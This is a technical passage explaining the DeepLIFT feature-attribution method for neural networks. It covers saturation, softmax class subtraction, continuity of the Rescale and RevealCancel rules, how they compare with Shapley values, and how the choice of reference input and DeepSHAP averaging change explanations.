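A sigmoid at the end of a network also saturates. In the earlier example with a logit of x₁ + x₂, the sigmoid's derivative at (100, 0) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but the Rescale multiplier is 0.5/100 = 0.005. At (100, 100) the multiplier is half as large, so x₁'s contribution to the probability also halves. Ten features with a value of 100 would each contribute only 0.05.

DeepLIFT avoids the vanishing gradient, but summation-to-delta requires it to divide a fixed 0.5 among all the features that push the output in the same direction. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the logit.

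Their advice fixes the problem only at the last function. The OR network has the same problem, since with (0, 0) as the reference, i₁ contributes 1 on the input (1, 0) but 0.5 on the input (1, 1). If a ReLU like this is in the middle of a larger network, no choice of output avoids the problem. Low scores for several redundant features are therefore normal in DeepLIFT, and comparing one feature's scores across inputs is risky even when the scores are for a logit.

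### Subtracting the other classes

With a softmax, the logit has a drawback of its own. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A feature that adds 5 to every logit therefore has no influence on the classification, yet DeepLIFT assigns it a contribution of 5 to the logit of whichever class the user asks about.

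In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding the same large term to all its logits. The term depended only on the top left corner of a late layer. The altered network gave the same probabilities as the original for every image. But when they applied Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces heatmaps, to the logits, it highlighted the top left corner whatever the image showed. It gave the same heatmaps as before when applied to the probabilities. They note that many of the same considerations extend to DeepLIFT.

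Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a correction, which subtracts a feature's average contribution over all n classes:

C′(x→yᵢ) = C(x→yᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x→yⱼ)

The feature that adds 5 to every logit now scores 5 − 5 = 0, and the term that Lerma and Lucas added would cancel too. The 2016 paper makes the same correction in the network itself. It subtracts the average of each feature's last-layer weights over the classes from each of those weights, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

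The corrected scores explain how far a class's logit has moved relative to the average logit, which counts every class equally, even implausible ones. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang argue for weighting the other classes by their softmax probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 without the target class. For gradients, this gives the same scores as explaining the target class's probability p, except for a common factor of p(1 − p), which vanishes when the network is confident.

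Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and all logits are 0 on the reference. Feature x₁ contributes 4 to A, 4 to B and nothing to C, while x₂ contributes 2 to A alone. The logits are then 6, 4 and 0. For class A, the possible targets give these scores:

| What the scores explain | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Logit of A minus the mean logit | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
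| Logit of A minus the weighted logits of B and C | 0.07 | 2 | 2.07 |
| Log-probability of A | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

B is the only serious alternative to A, and x₁ doesn't help distinguish between them. The weighted version reflects this, while subtracting the mean gives the features equal scores. With more classes, subtracting the mean changes the scores even less. If x₁ favoured two classes out of 200, its average contribution would be 0.04 and its corrected score 3.96.

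Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) saw this in practice in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. With a classifier for 200 bird species, heatmaps for the plain logit and the mean-subtracted logit looked almost identical. In images with two plausible species, they also blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM scored as positive for the less likely one. That species' average probability relative to its rival rose from 0.288 to 0.461 when logit scores were used to choose the regions, and to 0.759 when weighted scores were used. These experiments used gradient methods, so they are evidence about what to explain rather than about DeepLIFT itself.

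Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer explaining probabilities over pre-softmax scores, partly because the training loss for an example depends only on the probability of the correct class. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. DeepLIFT only partly fits this exception, because its scores for a saturated probability shrink but do not vanish.

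The last row of the table follows *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which applies slopes between two runs to language models and explains the log-probability of a response. Its rule also subtracts a weighted average over the classes, but the weights come from the probabilities in both runs and include the target class. The contributions add up exactly to the change in log-probability, which in the example is ln 0.879 − ln 0.333 = 0.97. However, a log-probability cannot rise above zero, so confident predictions still limit the size of the contributions. In the sigmoid example, the total change in log-probability is about 0.69 at both (100, 0) and (100, 100), and the contribution of x₁ halves as before.

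## Contributions that jump, and when DeepLIFT's do not

Gradient scores can also jump when the input has barely changed. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10:

y = ReLU(x − 10)

The output stays at 0 until x reaches 10 and then rises at the same rate as x. With 0 as the reference input, the scores are:

| x | Output | Gradient×input score of x | Remainder due to the bias | DeepLIFT contribution of x |
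|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | −10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 |

The output grows by 0.01 from the first row to the second, but the gradient×input score grows by 10.01. The bias receives the remaining −10, which no heatmap of the features would show.

A ReLU's output is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the bend. Gradient×input multiplies the slope by the input x, so the contribution it assigns jumps by the value of x at that point.

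DeepLIFT uses the slope from the reference instead. The pre-activation is −10 at the reference and 0.01 at x = 10.01, so the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001. The multiplier then grows gradually and reaches 0.5 at x = 20.

Shrikumar and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the difference-from-reference, which is continuous. That is true of every unit in a ReLU network, but it doesn't guarantee that contributions are continuous. The threshold unit has only one feature, so summation-to-delta makes that feature's contribution equal to Δy, and any method with this property would behave the same way. With several features, their total contribution still can't jump, but the way it is divided among them can change abruptly.

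*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* measures this by summing the absolute changes in scores between two inputs and dividing by the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio over all pairs measures how unstable the explanation is. For the first two rows of the table, the ratio is about 500 for gradient×input and 0.5 for DeepLIFT. If scores jump, the ratio has no upper limit, because the inputs can move closer together while the change in scores stays the same. Sarpong and Commey list continuity and an upper limit on such a ratio (Lipschitz stability) as separate axioms, the second of which is stricter.

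### A condition for continuity

Shrikumar and colleagues base their argument on a single unit and give no proof for whole networks. The condition below takes a few steps to derive, though it is not a published theorem.

Keep the reference fixed and let the input vary. A feature's contribution is its difference-from-reference times a sum of products of weights and Rescale multipliers. The weights are constant and the feature's difference varies continuously, so only the multipliers could cause a jump. Each multiplier depends on the input only through the unit's pre-activation z, which is itself continuous. The remaining question is whether the multiplier jumps as z varies. For a ReLU, the answer depends on the reference pre-activation z⁰:

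| Reference pre-activation | Multiplier for z < 0 | Multiplier for z > 0 | At z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁰ < 0 | 0 | z / (z + \|z⁰\|) | Both sides approach 0 |
| z⁰ > 0 | z⁰ / (z⁰ + \|z\|) | 1 | Both sides approach 1 |
| z⁰ = 0 | 0 | 1 | Jump from 0 to 1 |

Sums and products of continuous functions are continuous, so Rescale contributions vary continuously with the input if no ReLU has a reference pre-activation of exactly zero. Under this condition, continuity holds even at z = z⁰, where the ratio becomes 0/0, because the ReLU has a derivative at z⁰ and the ratio approaches it.

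This is because the multiplier is the fraction of the distance between z⁰ and z that lies above zero. When z⁰ is −10, this fraction grows from 0 as z rises past zero. When z⁰ is 0, the whole distance lies either above or below zero, so the fraction is always 1 or 0.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The unit ReLU(x) with reference 0 violates it, but its only feature contributes ReLU(x), which is continuous. Sigmoid, tanh and other functions with a continuous derivative don't need the condition, because their Rescale multiplier is the average derivative between z⁰ and z, which is also continuous.

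Max-pooling units fall outside the guarantee. Captum gives the whole rise in a maximum to the value that is largest on the actual input. Suppose the two pooled values are (0.5, 0) on the reference. On the input (2.01, 2), the first value receives 1.51 and the second receives nothing, but on (1.99, 2), the second receives 1.5 and the first receives nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to handle max operations.

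Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, come closest to a published result on DeepLIFT's continuity. They state that its scores are stable under small input changes "away from activation-boundary transitions", that is, when no unit crosses its threshold. This leaves out the crossings, where gradient×input jumps. Their proof also treats the multipliers as constant between crossings, but the threshold unit's multiplier goes from 0.001 to 0.5 while the unit stays active. Their conclusion still holds because the multipliers change continuously between crossings. The condition above extends the conclusion to the crossings, provided z⁰ is not zero.

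### The min network

Shrikumar and colleagues themselves provide a network that violates the condition. It computes the smaller of two inputs:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs i₁ − i₂, and subtracting this from i₁ leaves i₂. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and i₁ remains. With (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's pre-activation is 0 at the reference.

At (2.01, 2), the pre-activation is 0.01 and the multiplier is 0.01/0.01 = 1. The first input contributes 2.01 directly and −2.01 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and the second contributes 2 through the ReLU. At (1.99, 2), the pre-activation is −0.01 and the multiplier is 0, so the first input contributes 1.99 and the second contributes 0.

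The output has moved only from 2 to 1.99, but all the credit has moved from one input to the other. At (2, 2), the multiplier is 0/0, and the derivative can't replace it because a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Whoever implements the method has to choose a value. A multiplier of 0 gives the inputs scores of 2 and 0, and a multiplier of 1 gives them 0 and 2.

Shrikumar and colleagues object to the Rescale scores here because one of the two relevant inputs always gets a score of zero. They don't mention the jump, although it contradicts their general statement that DeepLIFT avoids artifacts from discontinuous gradients. In this network, their RevealCancel rule gives each input half of the minimum, so its scores don't jump.

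A contribution is supposed to account for the whole change from the reference, and the path from (0, 0) to (2.01, 2) is almost the same as the path from (0, 0) to (1.99, 2). Both inputs had to rise in both cases, so there is little reason for their contributions to jump between the two points. The jump does match how the output responds to small changes, since a small change in i₁ has no effect at (2.01, 2) and a small change in i₂ has none at (1.99, 2), but that response is not the whole change from the reference. Still, continuity alone is weak evidence that a method is good. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a method returning the same random scores for every input would satisfy their stability axiom.

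A bias doesn't rule out such jumps, because the reference may cancel it. In the OR network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), the ReLU has a bias of 1, but its pre-activation is 0 when the reference is (1, 0). The Rescale contributions are −1 and 0.99 on the input (0, 0.99), but both are 0 on (0, 1.01).

### References near the kink

Moving the min network's reference to (0.5, 0) leaves the reference output at 0 but raises the reference pre-activation to 0.5. At (2.01, 2), the pre-activation falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the ReLU's output falls by the same amount, so the multiplier is 1. The features exceed their references by 1.51 and 2, so the first contributes 1.51 − 1.51 = 0 and the second contributes 2.

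At (1.99, 2), the pre-activation falls by 0.51 and the output falls by 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. The first input contributes 1.49 × (1 − 0.98), or about 0.03, and the second contributes 2 × 0.98, or 1.96. The contributions still sum to 1.99, and neither has jumped.

The result is less reassuring when the reference is closer to the kink:

| Reference | Contributions at (2.01, 2) | Contributions at (1.99, 2) |
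|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 2 | 1.99 and 0 |
| (0.001, 0) | 0 and 2 | 1.81 and 0.18 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0 and 2 | 0.17 and 1.82 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 and 2 | 0.03 and 1.96 |

The second row is mathematically continuous, but a user comparing these two inputs would hardly be able to tell it from a jump. By the formulas above, the steepest slope of the multiplier is 1/|z⁰|, which is 2 for the last row and 1,000 for the second.

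Moving the reference off the kink also determines which input gets most of the credit near the boundary. With (0, 0.5) as the reference, the contributions are 1.97 and 0.03 at (2.01, 2), and 1.99 and 0 at (1.99, 2). These don't jump either, but most of the credit now goes to the first input, whereas with the previous reference it went to the second. At exactly (2, 2), the contributions are 0 and 2 with the reference (0.001, 0), but 2 and 0 with (0, 0.001). The slope between two points is the same whichever of them is the reference, so a tiny change in the reference can cause a jump just as a tiny change in the input can.

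Users can check for this problem without running the network again by looking for values near zero among the reference pre-activations that DeepLIFT already stores for each unit. Choosing a nonzero reference input does not always avoid the problem, since (1, 1) also puts the min network's ReLU at its kink. Image classifiers may have a similar problem with uniform references, because a filter that compares neighbouring pixels, with weights that sum to zero, has a reference pre-activation equal to its bias whether the reference is black, grey or white.

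Scores for trained networks can change a lot under small changes to the input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, applied the Rescale rule to SqueezeNet, an image classifier, using the dataset's average colour as the reference. They took 512 correctly classified images and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The same was true of plain gradients and integrated gradients. Changes optimised to alter the explanation had a much larger effect, without changing the predicted class.

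This experiment can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope, because a step of 8 is not infinitesimal. Rankings also exaggerate the change when many pixels have similar scores. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. They add that the instability may come from the network, in which case even a method that describes the network correctly would give unstable scores.

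### Networks without biases

The min network's ReLU sits at its kink because it has no bias and the reference is zero. This is a general problem. Ancona and colleagues proved that if a network has no biases, all its nonlinear units are ReLUs, and the reference is all zeros, the Rescale rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient×input.

Their proof uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes shares of the output backwards through the network, but a shorter argument works too. A weighted sum of zeros is zero, so every pre-activation and activation is zero on the reference. Each multiplier is then ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, the same values as ReLU's derivative.

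Every ReLU in such a network violates the condition, so all the jumps of gradient×input return. Ancona and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they write that the ratio f(z)/z approaches the derivative at zero for both ReLU and tanh. This is correct for tanh, so a bias-free tanh network keeps continuous Rescale scores even with a zero reference. But a ReLU has no derivative at zero, because its ratio is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z.

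The size of a jump depends on how much the features cancel. For the unit ReLU(i₁ − i₂) alone, the contributions are 2.01 and −2 at (2.01, 2), and both are 0 at (1.99, 2). Their sum changes by only 0.01 because the two large contributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The threshold unit cannot show this effect because it has only one feature.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* uses a similar bias-free network to compute the larger of two positive inputs. Its gradient-based explanations jump where the inputs are equal, so DeepLIFT with a zero reference must jump there too. A version of LRP gives continuous scores for the same network, so explanations of this function do not have to jump, even when it is computed this way.

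Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, has the same weakness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves this with the function |y₁ − y₂| and the reference (0, 0), which again lies on the kink. When y₁ is 1, the score for y₁ is −1 if y₂ is slightly larger and 1 if y₂ is slightly smaller, so the scores differ by 2 however close the two input points are. The paper reverses these signs, but the difference of 2 is correct. The Rescale rule gives the same scores if the network computes the function as ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + ReLU(y₂ − y₁). The paper's theorem also gives an upper limit on how fast integrated-gradients scores can change, but only for functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate, which excludes most ReLU networks.

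## Separating positive and negative contributions: the RevealCancel rule

On the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, the min network i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) outputs 1. The Rescale rule assigns all of this to i₂ and none to i₁, but the output depends on both inputs, since resetting either one to 0 while keeping the other unchanged reduces the output to 0. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that the network ignores i₁.

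The problem arises at the ReLU, where i₁ raises the pre-activation by 3 and i₂ lowers it by 1. Rescale applies a slope of 1 to both changes, so it assigns i₂ a contribution of −1 to the ReLU's output. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that i₂ lowers the output only because i₁ is present. If i₁ were 0, the ReLU would output 0 with or without i₂.

Functions like this are common. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the minimum is a logical AND, which a network needs to detect that two things are present together, such as the DNA patterns of two cooperating proteins.

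### Two contributors per unit

The RevealCancel rule sorts the terms wᵢΔxᵢ that enter a unit by sign. It adds up the positive ones to get Δz⁺ and the negative ones to get Δz⁻, and then works out separately what each sum does to the unit's output h = f(z):

Δh⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δh⁻ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

The first bracket in each line is the effect of adding that sum first, and the second is the effect of adding it after the other sum. Each line averages over the two orders, so Δh⁺ and Δh⁻ are the Shapley values of two contributors. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which they could join.

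For the ReLU in the min network at (3, 1), z⁰ is 0, Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −1:

| Order | Effect of the +3 | Effect of the −1 |
|---|---|---|
| +3 first | Output rises from 0 to 3 | Output falls from 3 to 2 |
| −1 first | Output rises from 0 to 2 | Output stays at 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The ReLU enters the network's output with weight −1, so the first input contributes 3 directly and −2.5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0.5. The second input contributes 0.5 through the ReLU. For any two positive inputs, the same calculation gives each of them half the minimum.

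Adding the two formulas leaves only f(z) − f(z⁰), so summation-to-delta holds. The rule divides each group's credit among its terms in proportion to their values, with a multiplier of Δh⁺/Δz⁺ for the positive group and Δh⁻/Δz⁻ for the negative group.

If all the terms have the same sign, one group is empty and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. The two rules also agree if f is a straight line over the entire range the calculation covers. Both rules therefore give the same scores for the earlier worked network, with contributions of 5 and 2.

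### Keeping two multipliers through the network

A unit's change now has a positive part and a negative part, and the backward pass must carry a multiplier for each. Ordinary backpropagation carries only one number per unit, which is probably why packages that override gradients don't implement the rule.

Shrikumar and colleagues then assign each unit to the next layer's positive or negative group by the sign of the unit's total weighted change, and put both of its parts in that group. If the total is zero because the parts cancel, they put half of each part in each group. Without this exception, a unit whose inputs had cancelled would pass no credit back to those inputs.

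This sorting brings back a kind of jump that RevealCancel avoids in the min network. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(5 + a − b) − 5 + u − v)

with zeros as the reference and b = 1, u = 2 and v = 1 on the input. At a = 1.01, the inner unit has risen by 0.01 and joins the positive group, and a contributes about 0.76. At a = 0.99, the inner unit has fallen by 0.01 and joins the negative group, and a contributes about 0.50. The output has changed only from 1.01 to 0.99. RevealCancel therefore doesn't guarantee continuous scores in networks with more than one hidden layer.

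Software can also give one function different scores depending on how it is written. When a program calls PyTorch's two-input minimum directly, Captum's code averages over both orders and would give scores of 0.5 and 0.5 at (3, 1). It would give 0 and 1 for the same minimum written with a ReLU.

### Half each, or everything to the smaller input

Half each isn't obviously the right answer. For the minimum, integrated gradients also gives all the credit to the smaller input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced that method, compare this result with the Shapley value's equal split and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other.

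The two answers are to different questions. Suppose a baker has enough flour for i₁ cakes and enough eggs for i₂. With flour for three and eggs for one, the baker can make one cake.

Integrated gradients gradually adds both ingredients to an empty cupboard, always in the ratio 3 to 1. Eggs are the limiting ingredient throughout, so they get all the credit for the cake. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which all the flour and all the eggs can be added. In each order, the cake becomes possible only when the second ingredient is added, so each ingredient gets half the credit.

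The first answer is more useful to a baker deciding what to buy next. The equal split doesn't show which ingredient is scarce, because it stays at half each whether there is flour for three cakes or for 300. But the first answer gives flour a score of zero, which would seem strange to someone asking what the cake required compared with an empty cupboard. DeepLIFT's purpose is to account for a difference from a reference, so the equal split seems better here, because resetting either input removes the whole output.

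Lundberg and Lee (2017) give some evidence about how people naturally assign credit in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They asked 52 people to divide the credit among three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 on a quiz and won 5 dollars because their best score was 5. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values, which are 3, 2 and 0 dollars here, than with the original DeepLIFT. But a question about sharing winnings encourages the kind of reasoning that the Shapley value formalises, so the result may not carry over to pixels.

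Sundararajan and colleagues also have practical objections to Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one ordering of them takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of the mixed inputs would also look unlike anything in the training data. RevealCancel avoids the first problem because it only evaluates each unit's function at two extra points. It only partly avoids the second, because although it never runs the network on a mixed image, it does compute what a unit would output with all its positive changes and none of its negative ones, which may never occur on real data.

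### Noise below a threshold

That hypothetical question also causes the rule's main drawback. Suppose a ReLU detects a DNA pattern and has a reference pre-activation of −2. A stretch of sequence without the pattern adds 3 and subtracts 2.5, so the pre-activation is −1.5 and the ReLU outputs 0.

Rescale passes nothing back, because the output hasn't changed. The +3 on its own would have switched the detector on with an output of 1, so RevealCancel assigns a total contribution of 0.5 to the positive terms and −0.5 to the negative terms. These scores sum to zero, but on a heatmap they would make the letters look as if they mattered.

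This is why Shrikumar and colleagues used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer on DNA. They found this combination less noisy than RevealCancel throughout. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse.

The choice depends on how we interpret a ReLU that outputs zero on both inputs. The ReLU also did this in the earlier example where one feature replaced another in the OR network, and RevealCancel's scores of −0.5 and 0.5 were informative there. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the unit's inputs can distinguish them.

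### From one unit to the whole network

Computing Shapley values for the whole network would require treating every feature as a separate contributor and running the network on combinations of actual and reference values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) describes how DeepLIFT's rules approximate these values. Rescale treats the pre-activation as a single contributor, whose Shapley value is Δh, and divides that value among the inputs in proportion to their terms. RevealCancel does the same with two contributors.

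*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) generalises the RevealCancel rule from two groups, positive and negative, to any number. More groups bring the result closer to the unit's exact Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

The proportional division within a group is the first source of error. At (3, 1), the three functions below all output 1 if both inputs take their actual values and 0 if either takes its reference value, so their Shapley values are identical.

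| Function | Shapley values | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ReLU(i₁/3 + i₂ − 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 3) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

RevealCancel corrects the first row but not the last, where both changes are positive and so belong to the same group. Both DeepLIFT rules also violate a property that Lundberg and Lee call consistency. If a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another, whatever the other features do, consistency requires its score to be at least as large too. In the table, i₁ has the same effects in all three rows, but neither rule gives it the same score in all three. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine consistency with summation-to-delta and zero scores for absent features.

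Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe the error for a single layer more generally. They expand a unit's output into a sum of terms, some involving one input and others a product of several. All three methods give a one-input term to its own input, but they divide the products differently:

- Shapley values divide a product equally among the inputs in it.
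- Rescale divides it by exponent, so x₁²x₂ goes two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂.
- RevealCancel gives half to the positive group and half to the negative group if the product involves both, and divides by exponent within each group.

RevealCancel therefore isn't always closer than Rescale to the Shapley values. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with positive changes in x₁ and x₂ and a negative change in x₃, Rescale correctly assigns 1/3 to each input, while RevealCancel assigns 1/4 each to x₁ and x₂ and 1/2 to x₃. The expansion needs a smooth function, so Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation for ReLU networks.

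The chain rule is the second source of error, and it remains even if every unit's own division is exact. Let a, b and c be 0 or 1, and let

h = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = ReLU(h + c − 1)

The output is 1 only if all three features are 1, so each has a Shapley value of one third. At the last unit, h and c correctly receive half each, and at the first unit, h's half is correctly split equally between a and b. The final scores for a, b and c are ¼, ¼ and ½, because the layered calculation treats a and b as one contributor when it compares them with c.

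Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, trace DeepLIFT's bias to these same two sources. Methods that sample random combinations of features have random errors that shrink with more samples, but DeepLIFT returns the same biased answer every time. They report that two alternatives for neural networks, DASP and ShapNets, have less bias. But the number of network evaluations DASP needs can grow with the square of the number of features, and ShapNets works only for specially designed networks.

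### Splitting at the mean

In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues propose a variant of RevealCancel that splits the terms at their mean instead of at zero, so it can separate terms of the same sign. It still uses two groups, so the computation it needs grows no faster than RevealCancel's. For ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 3) at (3, 1), the terms are 3 and 1 and their mean is 2, so each is in its own group and receives the correct contribution of 0.5.

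They tested the variant on the function

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100)

with a reference of zeros and 100 inputs whose values they drew at random between −1,000 and 1,000. Four features are few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. By average absolute error, the variant was much closer to them than Rescale and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel.

The input (−50, −50, −500, −500) shows how the variant can improve on the original and still be wrong. The output falls from 100 to 0:

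| Method | Each −50 | Each −500 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | −16.7 | −33.3 |
| Rescale and RevealCancel | −4.5 | −45.5 |
| Split at the mean | −25 | −25 |

The original rules attribute too little to the small changes, and the variant attributes too much. Its average error is 8.3, compared with 12.1 for the other two.

The test covers a single unit, so it measures the error from grouping but not the error from the chain rule. Chen and colleagues used Rescale for many of their other evaluations and called for more tests of RevealCancel on real models.

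## How the choice of reference changes the explanation

DeepLIFT's scores explain why the network gave one output rather than another, and the reference input determines what the other output is. The worked network y = 2h₁ − h₂ shows how much depends on this. The network, the input (2, 1) and the Rescale rule are the same in every row below:

| Reference | Question | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
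|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Why 5 rather than −2? | 5 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | Why 5 rather than 2? | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | Why 5 rather than 4? | −2.5 | 3.5 |

These scores are consistent because x₁ = 2 gives a higher output than x₁ = 0 and a lower output than x₁ = 3.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same effect in a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave chaotically, like weather. Changing the reference for integrated gradients changed which variables looked important. The paper says that neither explanation is wrong and "only the question differs". It also warns that a variable may look important only because its value is furthest from the reference.

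The choice of reference also matters for methods with no visible reference. Sarpong and Commey hold that every method whose scores add up to a prediction compares that prediction with something, if only implicitly. Their examples of references include a blurred copy of an image and a paraphrase of a sentence.

### The blind spot at the reference value

In DeepLIFT, a feature's score is its multiplier times its difference-from-reference, so a feature with the same value in the input and the reference always scores zero. In the second row of the table, for example, x₁ has a multiplier of 3 but a score of 0.

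With a black reference image, black pixels always score zero because they don't differ from the reference. This is true even if a network recognises a black horse partly by its colour. Very dark pixels also tend to score low because they differ only slightly from the reference. With a white reference, white pixels would score zero instead.

The choice of reference also affects whether an explanation can show that empty space matters. Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of handwritten zeros using 100 random digit images as references, and the blank centre of the zero counted as evidence that the digit was a zero. They note that a blank reference image, like the one Shrikumar and colleagues used for digits, would not have revealed this.

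Chen and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 75.56 per cent of the test images correctly. They explained its outputs for three pictures of black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. They first used a single black image as the reference, then used 1,000 random training images and averaged the scores over them.

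The pixels were grouped by brightness, and the absolute scores in each group were added up. With the black reference, dark pixels received little of the total, although the pictures contained many of them. With the 1,000 training images as references, dark pixels received a large share. Integrated gradients and IME, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling, showed the same bias against dark pixels when the reference was black.

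Three pictures chosen for their black objects can't show how often this matters in practice, and the zero scores for pure black follow from the formula. The comparison also changes both the number of references and their colour. A single grey reference could also have given black pixels nonzero scores.

A pixel that affects the output can still score zero when scores are averaged over many references. If the output is a linear function of the pixels, a pixel's average score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value in the references. A pixel whose value equals that average scores zero, because its contributions against darker and brighter references cancel.

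### An older man and two comparison groups

When the data describe people, choosing a reference means choosing whom to compare a person with. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict death within 15 years, using data on people aged 25 to 74 who took part in NHANES I, a US health survey. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man twice, first using 1,000 random people from the training data as references and then using 1,000 random men over 60.

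Age and gender were prominent when the references came from the general population, because those references included many women and younger people. When the references were older men, gender had no effect, age had less, and physical activity had much more.

The change for gender comes from the same blind spot as before, since the man has the same value for gender as every reference. Age matters less because the references are closer to his age. The change for physical activity is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that activity may increase active life expectancy more in older people, which would mean a larger multiplier. In their preprint, they instead pointed out that older people are less active, which would mean a larger difference-from-reference. We can't tell these explanations apart from the contributions alone.

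The man's predicted risk is the same in both comparisons, and only the starting point changes, from the average prediction for the general population to the average for older men. In an earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues compared a 67-year-old man with men over 60 and wrote that he "may not have cause for concern". That conclusion goes too far, because the scores could show that his risk was ordinary for his group but not that it was low.

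Comparing a male patient with other men removes gender from the explanation. This can help a doctor who is looking for something the patient can change, but an auditor couldn't use that comparison to check whether the model treats men and women differently.

Chen and colleagues propose choosing the comparison group by clustering the training data on meaningful traits that people generally can't change, such as age and gender. They formed eight clusters and used the older male cluster to explain predictions for its 1,137 members. Age scores then centred on zero, gender no longer mattered in the explanations, and the ranking of the other features changed.

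They tested the result by replacing features with the older men's average values, starting with the highest-scoring features, and recording how the predictions changed. Scores based on older male references did substantially better than scores based on the general population. This supports the claim that the former explain predictions relative to older men. But using older men's values as replacements favoured those references.

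### Attribute first, then average

Both experiments used DeepSHAP, which extends DeepLIFT to a set of references. It calculates the contributions against each reference separately and then averages them. For K references r₁ to r_K, the score of feature i is

(1/K) · [Cᵢ(x, r₁) + Cᵢ(x, r₂) + … + Cᵢ(x, r_K)]

These averages sum to the output on the actual input minus the average output on the references.

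It would be cheaper to average the references first and run DeepLIFT once. The original DeepSHAP of Lundberg and Lee did this, but it gives a different answer when the network is nonlinear. Take ReLU(x) at x = 2, with −2 and 2 as the references:

| Procedure | Reference | Reference output | Contribution of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the references first | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attribute against each reference | −2 | 0 | 2 |
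| | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the two attributions | | 1 | 1 |

The two contributions differ because the ReLU outputs 0 on the average of the two references, but its average output on them is 1. An output of 2 is 1 more than that average output, so 1 is the right contribution when comparing the input with the references as a group. The contribution of 2 comes from comparing the input with 0, which is not one of the references. With photographs, this would be like comparing a picture with the blur produced by averaging 1,000 others.

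For a linear function, averaging the contributions from separate references gives the same result as using the average reference. If f(x) = x, the separate contributions are 4 and 0, which average to 2, and the average reference also gives 2.

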